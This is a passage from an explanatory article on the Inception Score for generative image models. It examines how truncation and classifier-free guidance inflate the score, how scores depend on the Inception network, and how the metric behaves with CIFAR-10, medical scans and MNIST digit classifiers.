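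These comparisons involve very different kinds of model, so many things could explain the result. Ravuri and Vinyals also ran a more controlled test, in which they changed only the truncation of BigGAN-deep. A lower truncation value means a stricter limit on the random numbers. The table shows five of their eight settings:

| Truncation value | Inception Score | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
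|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 339.06 | 20.75 | 5.11% |
| 0.5 | 316.31 | 14.37 | 15.66% |
| 1.0 | 214.64 | 7.42 | 39.07% |
| 1.5 | 109.39 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| 2.0 | 49.54 | 28.67 | 40.98% |

The images with the highest score were nearly useless for training a classifier. Across all eight settings, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.86. Ravuri and Vinyals attribute this to within-class collapse, in which images of the same class lack variety. A classifier that has seen only one kind of balloon may not recognise the others.

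A set of images with a high score can still help train a classifier. When generated images were added to the real training set instead of replacing it, some of the images with strict truncation raised top-five accuracy by about 0.2%, while VQ-VAE-2's images lowered it. Clear and typical pictures may be more useful when real photographs already supply the variety. Classification accuracy also misses some faults. A generator that copied the training set would do exactly as well as the real photographs, and one that mixed good images with pure noise could also do well.

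In another test, Ravuri and Vinyals used VQ-VAE-2 to compress and reconstruct real training photographs. The reconstructions looked almost identical to the originals, and a classifier trained on them reached 69.90% accuracy, but their Inception Score was 203.89, compared with 331.83 for the originals. BigGAN-deep scored higher than the reconstructions at a truncation value of 1.0, even though a classifier trained on its images was far less accurate. Ravuri and Vinyals conclude that the score penalises some images heavily for differences that people barely notice. However, the originals had an unfair advantage because Inception had trained on them. The reconstructions' score is much closer to the 234 that Brock and colleagues found for validation photographs.

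### How guidance raises the score

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image remains. Most class-conditional ones use guidance, which pushes every step further towards the requested class. Ho and Salimans (2022) explain in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* why this raises the Inception Score.

In the original method, called classifier guidance, a separate classifier steers the sampling steps. In theory, this multiplies the probability of producing an image x of class c by p(c|x)^w, where p(c|x) is the classifier's probability for the class and w is the strength of the guidance. Easily classified images therefore become more common. The Inception Score is higher for such images, so it goes up.

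In the example with two bell curves, setting w = 4 moves the average of the class centred on 1 to about 2.1 and reduces its variance from 2 to about 1.1. The other class changes in the same way on the negative side. The score rises from 1.22 to 1.40, although the data are less varied and further from the true distribution.

Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced, doesn't need a classifier. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image twice, once with the class label and once without it. The program then combines the two estimates:

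(1 + w) × estimate with label − w × estimate without label.

For example, if the estimates for one pixel are 0.5 with the label and 0.4 without it, a strength of w = 3 gives 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8. The formula exaggerates the difference the label makes. With w = 0, the result is just the estimate with the label.

Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 ImageNet images of 128×128 pixels at each of many strengths. These are some of the results for 256 steps:

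| Guidance strength w | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.45 | 7.27 |
| 0.3 | 158.47 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 297.98 | 7.86 |
| 4 | 421.03 | 21.53 |

A little guidance improves both measures, but with more, the score keeps rising while FID gets worse. The images for w = 0 and w = 1 have almost the same FID, but their Inception Scores are 82 and 298. Every row uses the same network, so comparing two models means little unless both use guidance of a suitable strength or neither uses any.

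Ho and Salimans developed classifier-free guidance partly to test the suspicion that classifier guidance worked only by fooling classifiers, much as the optimised images that scored 986 did. Their method raises the score without using a classifier, so guidance doesn't depend on fooling one. In their samples, individual images become clearer as the guidance strength w increases, but the images also become less varied, and strongly guided ones often have oversaturated colours.

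Other measures detect the loss of variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) tested the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageNet classes with guidance weights from 3.5 to 7.5. As the weight increased, recall fell, meaning the generated images covered less of the range of real ones. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set, also fell.

### Scores above those of real photographs

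ImageNet generation papers from 2025 and 2026 often still report the Inception Score, but usually alongside FID. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports both, and three other measures, for the version of its model with the lowest FID. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) calls the score "an additional class-conditional generation metric". Some papers, such as *Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025) and *AdvFD* (2026), use FID and related distances but not the Inception Score.

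Other papers rely on the score more. *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents its score of 259.22, the highest in its comparison, as evidence of "image diversity and fidelity". The score is weak evidence of diversity for a class-conditional model because it hardly reflects variety within classes. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) uses the score as one of several indirect signs that a model produces fewer images unlike any real ones. This makes some sense if such images confuse the classifier, but the bell-curve example shows that a classifier can also make very confident predictions on unrealistic data.

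The scores of real photographs are a useful comparison. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, evaluated real images and many generators with the same code, using 50,000 images of 256×256 pixels each. The table shows some of their results. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones.

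| Images | Inception Score | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 232.2 | 1.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 256.7 | 2.12 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| RAE-XL | 261.0 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| DDT-XL | 309.3 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| pMF-H, further trained to reduce FID and similar distances | 310.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| PixNerd-XL | 318.8 | 2.10 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Every generator in the full comparison scored higher than the real photographs, with scores from 256.7 to 318.8. But when Yang and colleagues asked people to choose between real and generated images, people preferred the real ones, even over those from the strongest generator in the test. A score above the real photographs' 232 therefore doesn't show that a model's images are better than real ones. As with the bell curves, the generators probably scored higher because real photographs include cluttered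 scenes and odd angles, which guided generators produce less often.

(The figure of 232.2 also agrees well with Brock and colleagues' 234. Both are far above the 63.7 that Barratt and Sharma reported for the ImageNet validation photographs, which fits the guess that those photographs were in order of class.)

FID has a similar problem, since several generators have a better (lower) FID than real photographs, which score 1.68. So does PickScore, an automatic measure of which images people would prefer. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) reports a model that beats real photographs on PickScore.

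Once models score above real images, it is unclear whether a higher score is an improvement. In *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of further training a generator called JiT, at three model sizes. They judged the results mainly by FDr6, which averages the distance from real images over the features of six networks. At every size, the version with the best FDr6 had the lowest Inception Score reported for any further-trained version. At the largest size, that version scored 301.9, while another with a worse FDr6 scored 328.1.

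A very high score doesn't prove that something has gone wrong, either. One of Yang and colleagues' models reached 399.4 after extra training. Its FID worsened from 3.31 to 7.71, but its FDr6 improved from 13.70 to 5.85, and the researchers judged that its images showed better-structured objects.

Models with different FIDs can have the same Inception Score. In *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026), which used no guidance, the two largest models had the same score but FIDs of 6.81 and 7.27. In other cases the two measures agree. *Energy-Guided Flow Matching* (2026) improved a 512×512 model's FID from 1.81 to 1.68 and its Inception Score from 278.6 to 295.5. The lower FID is the better evidence of progress here, because the model's score was probably already above that of real photographs. BigGAN reported a score of about 241 for real validation images at this size.

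Brock and colleagues found a more sensible use for the real photographs' score. Besides reporting the best values, they adjusted the truncation until BigGAN-deep scored 232.5 at 256×256 pixels, about the same as the validation photographs, and reported the FID at that setting, 8.1. Researchers could choose the strength of guidance in the same way, to compare models at equal scores instead of rewarding whichever one has lost the most variety.

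## How far does the score depend on the Inception network itself?

The score depends heavily on the network. Copies of Inception that classify photographs about equally well can give the same images scores that differ by 15%. The network's predictions are also harder to interpret when the images are unlike the ImageNet photographs it was trained on.

### Three networks for the same task

*A Note on the Inception Score* compares three implementations of Inception on the same real images, using 50,000 images in ten splits:

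| Implementation | CIFAR-10 training images | ImageNet validation photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v2, TensorFlow | 11.237 ± 0.11 | 63.028 ± 8.311 | 75.6% |
| Inception v3, PyTorch | 9.737 ± 0.148 | 63.702 ± 7.869 | 77.2% |
| Inception v3, Keras | 10.852 ± 0.181 | 65.938 ± 8.616 | 77.7% |

The highest and lowest scores for CIFAR-10 differ by 1.50, three times the 0.50 gap between the 2016 method and S-GAN in the March 2017 ranking. A researcher who took a rival's score from a paper and computed their own with another software library could therefore report an improvement that came only from the library, or hide a real one.

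No single correction factor would make the networks' scores match, because the TensorFlow network gives the highest score for CIFAR-10 but the lowest for ImageNet. The scores also differ less on ImageNet, where the highest is only 5% above the lowest, probably because all the networks were trained on photographs like these.

Barratt and Sharma attribute the differences in score to the network's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Training starts from random weights, so two runs end with different weights even if their accuracy is almost the same. This explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because one of the three networks has a different design and the libraries may also prepare the images differently. Training one design several times and changing nothing else would be a cleaner test, though the cause hardly matters to someone comparing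 published scores.

The network in the original code also has 1,008 outputs instead of 1,000. According to Lightrun's *Why choose num_classes=1008 when creating the model?*, a copy of a discussion between programmers, the extra eight are left over from an older system inside Google and have no use. The original score apparently counts them anyway. The maintainer of a popular FID program calls this a bug, but says that anyone who wants scores comparable with earlier ones has to reproduce it. The effect is probably small if the unused outputs receive almost no probability.

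FID has the same weakness because it uses the same kind of network. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures for medical data, warns that different implementations of Inception may give incompatible FID values. The simplest remedy for both measures is to rescore all the models with the same program.

### CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet classes

Using one program doesn't help if the network's classes don't suit the images. Barratt and Sharma measured the average entropy of Inception's predictions for three kinds of image. The last column converts their figures into an effective number of classes:

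| Images | Average entropy | Effective number of classes in a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 1.97 bits | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 4.66 bits | 25 |
| Random pixels | 6.51 bits | 91 |

Barratt and Sharma compare the average entropy of the Inception network's predictions on different images, which for 1,000 classes can be at most just under 10 bits. They point out that CIFAR-10, at about 4.7 bits, is closer to random pixels (6.5) than to ImageNet (2.0), which casts doubt on the assumption that real objects get confident predictions. The comparison depends on the scale, because these entropies are equivalent to choosing among about 25, 91 and 4 equally likely classes, and 25 is much closer to 4 than to 91. Some of the uncertainty about CIFAR-10 may also come from enlarging such small images.

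Another cause is that many ImageNet classes are narrow. CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs, but Inception has to divide its probability among 120 breeds. If it divided all its probability evenly among those breeds for a picture of a dog, the entropy would be log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits. That is more than the average for random pixels, even though the network has correctly recognised the animal as a dog. An even division among 25 breeds would give 4.6 bits, about the CIFAR-10 average.

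Barratt and Sharma make the same argument about cats, but it explains less there. ImageNet has only five classes of house cat, and dividing the probability evenly among them gives 2.3 bits of entropy.

They also list the ten classes that Inception predicts most for CIFAR-10 images: moving van, sorrel, container ship, airliner, threshing machine, hartebeest, amphibian, Japanese spaniel, fox squirrel and milk can. They call several of these obscure and confusing and conclude that the average prediction is far from correct.

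The list is less strange than they suggest. They gloss sorrel as a garden herb, but in ImageNet it is a reddish-brown horse, and horses are one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. ImageNet's "amphibian" is a vehicle that can travel on land and water, so Inception may well assign that label to some cars and trucks. A hartebeest is an antelope, which is a reasonable guess for a deer, since ImageNet has no deer class. Milk cans and fox squirrels are harder to explain. No bird, frog or cat appears in the top ten, although these make up three tenths of the dataset. One possible reason is that Inception divides their probability among many classes, so none ranks high.

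### Trucks, birds and the diversity term

The uncertainty also varies by kind of object. In *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017) found that Inception's predictions have an average entropy of 2.14 for real CIFAR-10 trucks and 3.80 for real birds. These figures are apparently in nats, since Barratt and Sharma's average for the whole dataset is 3.23 nats. They correspond to about 8 effective classes for a truck and 45 for a bird.

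The confidence term therefore favours trucks over birds even when both are real photographs. Suppose a generator replaces half of its birds with equally realistic trucks. Birds are a tenth of CIFAR-10, so this changes 5% of the images and lowers the confidence term by 0.05 × 1.66, or 0.083 nats. If the diversity term stayed the same, the score would rise by about 9%. But the diversity term would probably fall as well, because the predictions for birds cover many classes that the predictions for trucks don't.

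Zhou and colleagues also tracked both terms while training a GAN on CIFAR-10. The diversity term usually fell, although under the standard explanation of the score it should rise as the generator learns to make more kinds of object.

A likely reason is that unclear images raise both terms. Early in training, Inception may spread each prediction over many classes, which also makes the average prediction broad. For example, if the effective number of classes is 100 for a single prediction and 400 for the average prediction, the score is 4. If these numbers fall to 25 and 250 as the images become clearer, the score rises to 10, although the diversity term falls from 5.99 to 5.52 nats.

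Real CIFAR-10 images are unevenly distributed over the ImageNet classes. A generator that imitates them perfectly should therefore have a diversity term well below the maximum of 6.91 nats. A higher value raises the score, even though it isn't necessarily better.

### Does the score measure diversity or quality?

Since neither term behaves as expected, Zhou and colleagues return to the original form of the score, the average KL divergence, which is large when the images get different predictions. They conclude that, with the ImageNet network, the score mainly measures diversity, and that there is no reliable evidence that it measures the quality of individual images.

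They support this with a simulation. They gave each artificial point its own class with complete confidence, removed some points at random, and recalculated the divergence. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of removed points. The divergence generally increased with the number of remaining classes.

The simulation shows that the formula can detect missing classes, but it provides little evidence about quality. It uses neither images nor the Inception network, and every prediction is certain by design, so the confidence term is always zero.

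In the test by Salimans and colleagues, workers found the top 1% of images harder to tell from real ones, which is some evidence that the score reflects quality. All these images came from the same generator, so a difference in diversity between models can't explain the result. But the filter may have favoured certain classes. If trucks get sharper predictions than birds, the top 1% may have contained many trucks, and the generator may have been good at trucks. A test within each class would have been more informative.

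Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that the score agrees with human judgement because models that make more varied images usually make better ones too. This could account for the rankings of whole models. Versions that had partly collapsed scored low in the 2016 ablation, and they would probably have looked bad to people too. "No reliable evidence" seems a little too strong given the test with the workers, but that test was small and its result had other possible explanations.

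Inception's narrow classes may even be an advantage for measuring diversity. A classifier with the ten CIFAR-10 classes gives the same prediction to every clear picture of a dog, so it can't detect within-class collapse. Inception may assign a poodle and a beagle to different classes. A set of clear pictures of ten dog breeds, in equal numbers, would score 1 with the ten-class classifier but 10 with a network that recognised each breed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this could make the ImageNet network a good choice for CIFAR-10.

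Their own experiments show that this advantage is unreliable. One of their GANs, a variant of AC-GAN, made very similar images within at least one class. They measured the similarity with MS-SSIM, which compares the structure of two images and is higher when they are more alike. When they reduced the weight of the class labels in the generator's training to a tenth, the highest class average fell from 0.61 to 0.35 and the obvious collapse disappeared. Yet the Inception Score also fell, from 7.41 to 7.19. The images may have become harder to classify, enough to outweigh the gain in variety, in which case the score was responding to more than diversity.

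### When a CIFAR-10 classifier ranks the same models

A different network could change every score without changing which model comes first. Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested whether the ranking changes too. They ran a hyperparameter sweep, training four kinds of GAN on CIFAR-10 many times with different settings, such as the learning rate. They scored the results twice, once with the ImageNet network and once with a network they had trained on CIFAR-10. This second network misclassified 5.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

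Of all the training runs, 15% ranked in the top half when scored with the ImageNet network but in the bottom half when scored with the CIFAR-10 network. Since the halves are equal in size, about another 15% must have done the reverse, so about 30% of the runs changed halves.

The figure would be 0% instead of 15% if the two rankings were identical, and 25% if they were unrelated. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, 15% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. The rankings are clearly related, but a researcher would often choose different settings depending on which one they used. Some of the runs that changed halves may have been close to the middle, where a small difference in score is enough to move a run from one half to the other.

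The choice of network also affected the paper's main comparison, which was between four GANs. α-GAN, which Rosca and colleagues had developed, scored best with the ImageNet network. With the CIFAR-10 network, α-GAN was competitive with DCGAN, and there was no clear winner. The real test images scored 11.25 with the ImageNet network and 9.18 with the CIFAR-10 network, which has a maximum score of 10.

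Rosca and colleagues conclude that a network trained on a different dataset can give misleading rankings. Their result shows that the two networks disagree, but establishing that the CIFAR-10 network is right would require an independent judgement of the images, such as human ratings of images from the runs that moved from one half of the ranking to the other.

Barratt and Sharma's three networks gave quite different scores to the same CIFAR-10 images, so some of the 15% may come from ordinary differences between networks. Comparing two CIFAR-10 networks, or two ImageNet networks, would help show how often networks trained on the same dataset disagree, but Rosca and colleagues didn't report either comparison.

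### Medical scans

CIFAR-10 at least shows animals and vehicles, many of which have some counterpart in ImageNet. Some researchers use the original score on images that have none. Mehwish, Shakir and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction*, compared three GANs on scans of knees, hearts and brains. The simplest GAN had an Inception Score of 2.9, while DCGAN and WGAN both had 9.0. (Another passage in the same paper gives 6.5 for the simplest GAN and 9.5 for the other two, without explaining the difference.)

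Mehwish and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign of better quality and more diversity, but they describe the score as exploratory and acknowledge that it is "not specifically designed for grayscale medical images". They suggest that future studies use FID or ratings by clinicians. Ratings by clinicians would help, but FID normally relies on the same ImageNet-trained network.

A score of 9.0 is hard to interpret here. The score can't exceed the effective number of classes in the average prediction, so that number must be at least nine for these scans. None of the classes Inception predicts can be correct, because ImageNet has no class for MRI scans. A perfect classifier of the three body parts would give a score of at most 3. Inception's higher score could reflect real differences in anatomy, but it could equally reflect differences in brightness or cropping.

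The ranking itself may be right. Mehwish and colleagues also used two measures that compare each reconstructed scan with the original, and the simplest GAN came last on both. Those measures are easier to trust for this task because the original is the correct image.

The Inception network can also fail by giving almost the same score to everything. Kahaki, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation*, tested two versions of an image generator on four datasets of stained tissue. The less trained version gave its images a visible colour cast, which further training removed. Yet with the Inception network, the two versions had identical scores on each dataset, and scores ranged only from 1.00 to 1.07 across the datasets. This wasn't strictly the Inception Score, because the researchers applied the formula to the network's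 normalised internal features instead of its class probabilities.

### Training the classifier on the same kind of images

Barratt and Sharma recommend using the original score only for generators trained on ImageNet. For any other dataset, they recommend keeping the formula but using a classifier trained on that dataset. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017), in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D_r(x)) Alternative*, give the same advice. They had seen the diversity term oscillate during training when it was computed with the ImageNet network, whereas a related quantity computed with a CIFAR-10 classifier improved steadily.

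The argument for scoring CIFAR-10 images with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is strong when the score uses class probabilities. A prediction of "milk can" for a CIFAR-10 image is wrong however confident it is, while the CIFAR-10 classifier's labels include the correct class. This classifier is also confident about nearly all real CIFAR-10 images, so an uncertain prediction is a more useful warning that something is wrong with a generated image.

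But a network trained on similar images isn't better for every measure. *M3-Score* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen generative models on four kinds of medical image. Rankings based on networks trained on ImageNet agreed more closely with experts' rankings than those based on networks trained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans. The comparison used the networks' internal features, as FID does, rather than the Inception Score, so it doesn't directly contradict the recommendation. It does suggest that researchers should test a new network against human judgement before relying on it.

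The recommendation also requires a suitable list of classes, which some datasets don't have. *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (2020) replaced Inception with one classifier for MNIST and another for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. MNIST already has the ten digits as classes, but CelebA only labels each face with 40 attributes, so the researchers picked four (male, black hair, smiling and young) and made each of their 16 combinations a class. A different choice of attributes could have given the same faces a different score.

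## What changes when a digit classifier replaces the Inception network?

The formula stays the same, but the score becomes a rough count of how many different digits the generator draws. The maximum score falls from 1,000 to 10, and real handwritten digits score between about 9.6 and 9.8. A generator scores close to 10 if it draws all ten digits about equally often and the classifier recognises nearly every image. Variation in the handwriting doesn't affect the score.

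### Computing the digit-classifier score

The procedure has one more stage than before, because the researcher has to supply the classifier:

1. Train a network on the 60,000 labelled MNIST training images to sort them into ten classes, 0 to 9.
2. Check its accuracy on the 10,000 test images.
3. Run the generated images through it and keep the ten probabilities for each.
4. Apply the usual formula, with K = 10.

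Generated digits normally have the same 28×28 pixels as real ones, so they can go into the classifier without being enlarged. Digit classifiers are also small, so computing the score many times during training takes little computation. *Near-Term Quantum-Classical Associative Adversarial Networks* (Anschuetz and Zanoci, 2019) computes it after every pass through the training data, for GANs whose input came from a small simulated quantum model.

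TensorFlow GAN makes the swap easy. Its *inception_metrics.py* builds the Inception Score function from a general "classifier score" function by fixing the classifier to a copy of Inception. A user can compute the score with a digit classifier by passing one to the general function.

*Uncertainty in Neural Processes* replaces the Inception network because the score is known to mislead when the images are unlike those in ImageNet. ImageNet has no classes for handwritten digits, so Inception's predictions for them can't be right. Anschuetz and Zanoci instead explain the swap by saying that the Inception network is only appropriate for colour images. This is a weak reason, since a program can copy a grey image into all three colour channels.

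The generated images still need no labels, but the score now depends on the labelled real digits used to train the classifier. The original score depends on labelled images too, though for a CIFAR-10 generator those images come from a different dataset. With MNIST, the classifier and the generator usually learn from the same 60,000 images.

Training the classifier on the same digits as the generator has a small effect on the score and a larger one on privacy. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (Schwabedal, Michel and Riontino, 2020) reports a score of 9.73 for real training digits and 9.61 for real test digits. The classifier is a little more confident about images it has seen, so a generator that copied the training set would score slightly higher than one that drew equally good new digits.

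Schwabedal and colleagues trained GANs with a method that limits how much any single training image can influence the generator, so that artificial data can be published without exposing the people the real data came from. They trained their classifier without this protection, and they point out that a real application would need to train it privately too. Otherwise, choosing a generator's settings by its score would let the private images influence that choice through the classifier. The Inception network avoids this problem because it was not trained on the digits.

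### A ceiling of ten

Real digits score a little below 10, mainly because the classifier is uncertain about some of them. MNIST's class imbalance has little effect. Its training set has 6,742 ones but only 5,421 fives, yet a perfectly confident classifier would still give it a score of 9.99. In *Generation of High-Resolution Handwritten Digits with an Ion-Trap Quantum Computer*, Rudolph, Toussaint and colleagues (2022) report 9.81 for the training digits and explain that some of them are not clearly identifiable. With MNIST's class balance, 9.81 corresponds to an average entropy of about 0.018 nats per image, and Schwabedal and colleagues' 9.73 to about 0.026.

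A digit-classifier score can't be compared with a score from the Inception network. For example, Barratt and Sharma's PyTorch copy of Inception gave real CIFAR-10 images a score of 9.74. The near match with Schwabedal and colleagues' 9.73 for real digits is a coincidence. The digits' score is about 9.99 effective classes across the whole set divided by 1.03 per image, and the CIFAR-10 score is roughly 250 divided by 25. The digits' score is close to its maximum of 10, while the CIFAR-10 score is about 1% of its maximum.

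Papers often report scores from both classifiers under the same name. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks via Primal-Dual Subgradient Methods* (Chen, Wang and Ge, 2018) tested a training method meant to stop generators from leaving out parts of the data. It reported an "inception score" of 9.8 on MNIST, using a digit classifier, and 4.53 on CIFAR-10, using the Inception network. The method may well work better on digits, but we can't tell by comparing scores from different classifiers.

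Scores from different classifiers are not directly comparable, but Anschuetz and Zanoci compare them. They note that their CIFAR-10 scores are lower than their MNIST scores "even though both data sets have 10 classes", and attribute this to the greater complexity of colour images. But the classifier for the CIFAR-10 images had 1,000 classes. In the same paper, the CIFAR-10 test set scores 11.31 and the MNIST test set about 9.75, so the same reasoning would imply that real photographs are simpler than real digits.

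Their conclusion is probably still right, because the generated digits scored close to real digits, while the generated CIFAR-10 images scored further below real ones. A sounder way to reach it is to compare each generator's images with real images, scoring both with the same classifier.

### Which digits appear

With a digit classifier, the diversity term is high when the ten digits appear equally often in the generated images, so the ideal result is easy to describe.

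*Uncertainty in Neural Processes* applies this to models that complete an image from a few visible pixels. Suppose the visible pixels of a digit rule out 1, 5 and 6 but fit the other seven. A good model should then produce clear examples of all seven. If it produces them equally often, its completions score 7. As more pixels appear, fewer digits remain possible, and the right score falls towards 1.

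A high score is therefore not always the goal here. A model whose completions still got a score of 7 when the visible pixels could only belong to a 3 would be ignoring those pixels. With few visible pixels, the models that *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* recommends scored clearly higher than the alternatives, but the paper says only that the score is "correlated with" the improvement visible in the images. It also reports how often the classifier predicted each digit in each set of 1,000 completions. Readers can use these frequencies to check whether the predicted digits fit the visible pixels, which they can't tell from the score alone.

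The diversity term can mislead if the real data are unbalanced. Zhou and colleagues object that the term is highest when the generated images are spread evenly across the classes, whatever the training data look like. For example, if one digit were half as common as each of the others in the real data, a generator that copied these proportions would score at most 9.85, while a less faithful generator that drew all ten digits equally often could score 10. For MNIST, the difference is only about 0.01.

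### How clearly they appear

The confidence term also becomes easier to interpret. Every real digit has a correct label among the classifier's classes, so a good classifier should give an uncertain prediction only when a digit is unclear.

The best figures come from CIFAR-10, where Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten classes and found that its predictions for 99.6% of the real images had an entropy below 0.05. If the entropy is in nats, the classifier gave more than 99% of the probability to one class for each of these images. A clearly higher entropy for a generated image therefore suggests that something is wrong with it, whereas with Inception even real photographs of birds had high entropy.

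The generated images had higher average entropies, at 0.124 for LabelGAN, 0.102 for a variant of AC-GAN and 0.079 for AM-GAN, the model that Zhou and colleagues proposed. If each model had produced the ten classes equally often, these entropies would correspond to ten-class scores of 8.83, 9.03 and 9.24.

The 99.6% figure probably slightly overstates how easy real images are to classify, because it comes from images the classifier was trained on. Rosca and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier gave real test images a score of 9.18. If its predictions were evenly spread over the classes, their average entropy was about 0.086, higher than for AM-GAN's images. The classifiers differ, so this doesn't mean that AM-GAN's images were clearer than real ones. It does suggest that the fairest standard for generated images is the entropy of real images the classifier has never seen.

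Low entropy is also only half of what one would like to know, since a classifier may be just as confident about noise.

### Handwriting makes no difference

A digit classifier gives clearer labels, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the resulting score can't detect within-class collapse. The classifier gives every clear 7 the same prediction, however it is written.

With a digit classifier, a program needs only ten stored pictures, one of each digit, to reach the maximum score, instead of the thousand it needs with Inception.

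Rudolph and colleagues found a milder case of this. Some of their generators received only 6 or 8 bits of random input, so they could make only 64 or 256 different images. These models got what the researchers call a "surprisingly high" score, although the images didn't look particularly clear to a person. A generator can score high with very few different images. If 64 clear images include six or seven of each digit, and all 64 appear equally often, the score is 9.97. The real training set, with 60,000 different images, scored 9.81.

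For CIFAR-10, the Inception network's separate classes for dog breeds may reveal some of the variety that a ten-class classifier misses. The argument for keeping Inception is much weaker for MNIST digits. ImageNet has no separate classes for 7s with and without a crossbar, so Inception would tell them apart only by accident.

A researcher could also give the digit classifier finer classes, for example by labelling 7s with and without a crossbar separately. A generator that never drew the crossbar would then score lower than one that drew both kinds of 7. But MNIST has no such labels, so someone would have to add them by hand, and the score would reflect only the differences that person had thought of.

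Combining digits is an easier way to get more classes, although it doesn't test handwriting either. Chen and colleagues combined three randomly chosen MNIST digits into one colour image, with one digit in each of the red, green and blue channels. Each of the 1,000 possible combinations counts as a class. They trained a classifier on these images and used it both to compute the score and to count how many combinations a generator produced. Their method produced about as many combinations as an earlier method that had reached 817, and more than a version of that earlier method that had reached 732.

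The maximum score is then 1,000 again, and missing digits lower the score much more. A generator that never draws a 4 in any channel can produce only 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, combinations, so its score is at most 729. The larger number of classes also brings back the problem of small samples: with 5,000 images, even a perfect generator would score about 10% too low. A generator that always draws the same image of each digit can still produce all 1,000 combinations and get the maximum score.

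### Little room at the top

Good generators of ordinary MNIST digits all score close to 10, so their scores differ little. The table shows the scores for some simple cases. Unless otherwise noted, all ten digits appear equally often and the classifier is certain about every image.

| What the generator produces | Score |
|---|---|
| All ten digits, equally often and clearly | 10 |
| The same, but always the same ten pictures | 10 |
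| 2% of images split evenly between two digits | 9.86 |
| One digit half as often as each of the others | 9.85 |
| 10% of images split evenly between two digits | 9.33 |
| One digit a tenth as often as each of the others | 9.33 |
| One digit missing | 9.0 |

If the classifier is split evenly between two digits, as it might be for something between a 4 and a 9, it gives each a probability of 0.5, and the image has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. If 2% of images are like this, the average entropy is 0.0139, and the score is 10 × e^−0.0139, or 9.86.

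A generator that never draws one of the digits has a serious fault, but it can still score 9.0 out of a maximum of 10, which looks like a good result. The table also shows that unclear images and an uneven mix of digits can lower the score by the same amount, so a reader can't tell from the score which fault a generator has.

For example, Chen and colleagues' method scored 9.8 and the baseline scored 8.8, but either of two faults could explain the baseline's lower score. The baseline may have generated nine digits about as clearly as real ones and never generated the tenth, or it may have generated all ten equally often but made about 18% of its images ambiguous between two digits. Their method was meant to prevent the first fault and has little to do with the second.

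Smaller differences are even harder to interpret. Rudolph and colleagues used a quantum model with 8 qubits to choose the generator's input, and compared it with an ordinary GAN that received 16 random bits. Over ten training runs each, the ordinary GAN averaged 9.20, and two versions of the simulated quantum model averaged 9.28 and 9.36. The gap between 9.20 and 9.36 is only 0.017 nats, the same as if 2.5% of the images had changed from ambiguous to clear, though the researchers call these results remarkable. A slightly more even mix of digits could have the same effect, and they note that the score is very sensitive to imbalance. Anschuetz and Zanoci's quantum model beat its classical rivals by a similar amount, about 2%.

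These gains may be real, since each team used one classifier for all its models. But the score doesn't show whether the digits became clearer, more evenly mixed, or both.

The score is more useful for detecting bad generators. Schwabedal and colleagues' best ordinary GAN scored 8.51, and their privately trained GANs reached about 7.2. Private training adds random noise to the generator's training signal through the discriminator. When the researchers raised this noise slightly above a critical level, the score fell to about 3. A generator that scores 3 must be producing very unclear images, only a few of the digits, or some mixture of the two, and even an imprecise measure is enough to detect that failure.

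A digit classifier has only ten classes, compared with Inception's 1,000, so researchers can easily report more than a single score. They can publish the full average prediction as ten percentages, along with the average entropy of the predictions. The percentages would show whether a digit was missing from the generated images.

### Agreement with human judgement

Several of these papers mention that the Inception Score agrees with human judgement. Salimans and colleagues' evidence for this was limited even for CIFAR-10 and the Inception network, and it doesn't carry over to a different network and different images.

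There are also reasons to expect less agreement between the score and human judgement for digits. People would notice if a generator drew every 7 in the same way, but the classifier's predictions would not change. People may also be bothered by smudges and stray pixels that don't make a digit harder to classify. Rudolph and colleagues' small generators, for example, had high scores but produced unclear images. To choose examples to publish, the team first picked out the models with the highest scores and then selected among these by eye.

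The score is still somewhat related to what people see. Images from a generator that scores 3 will probably look bad to anyone. But to show that images scoring 9.4 look better than images scoring 9.2, someone would have to ask people to compare them.

### Every paper has its own classifier

People who use the original score can at least download the same copy of Inception, even if they don't always do so. For digits there is no standard classifier, and researchers usually train their own:

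| Study | Digit classifier | Accuracy | Score of real digits | Score of generated digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
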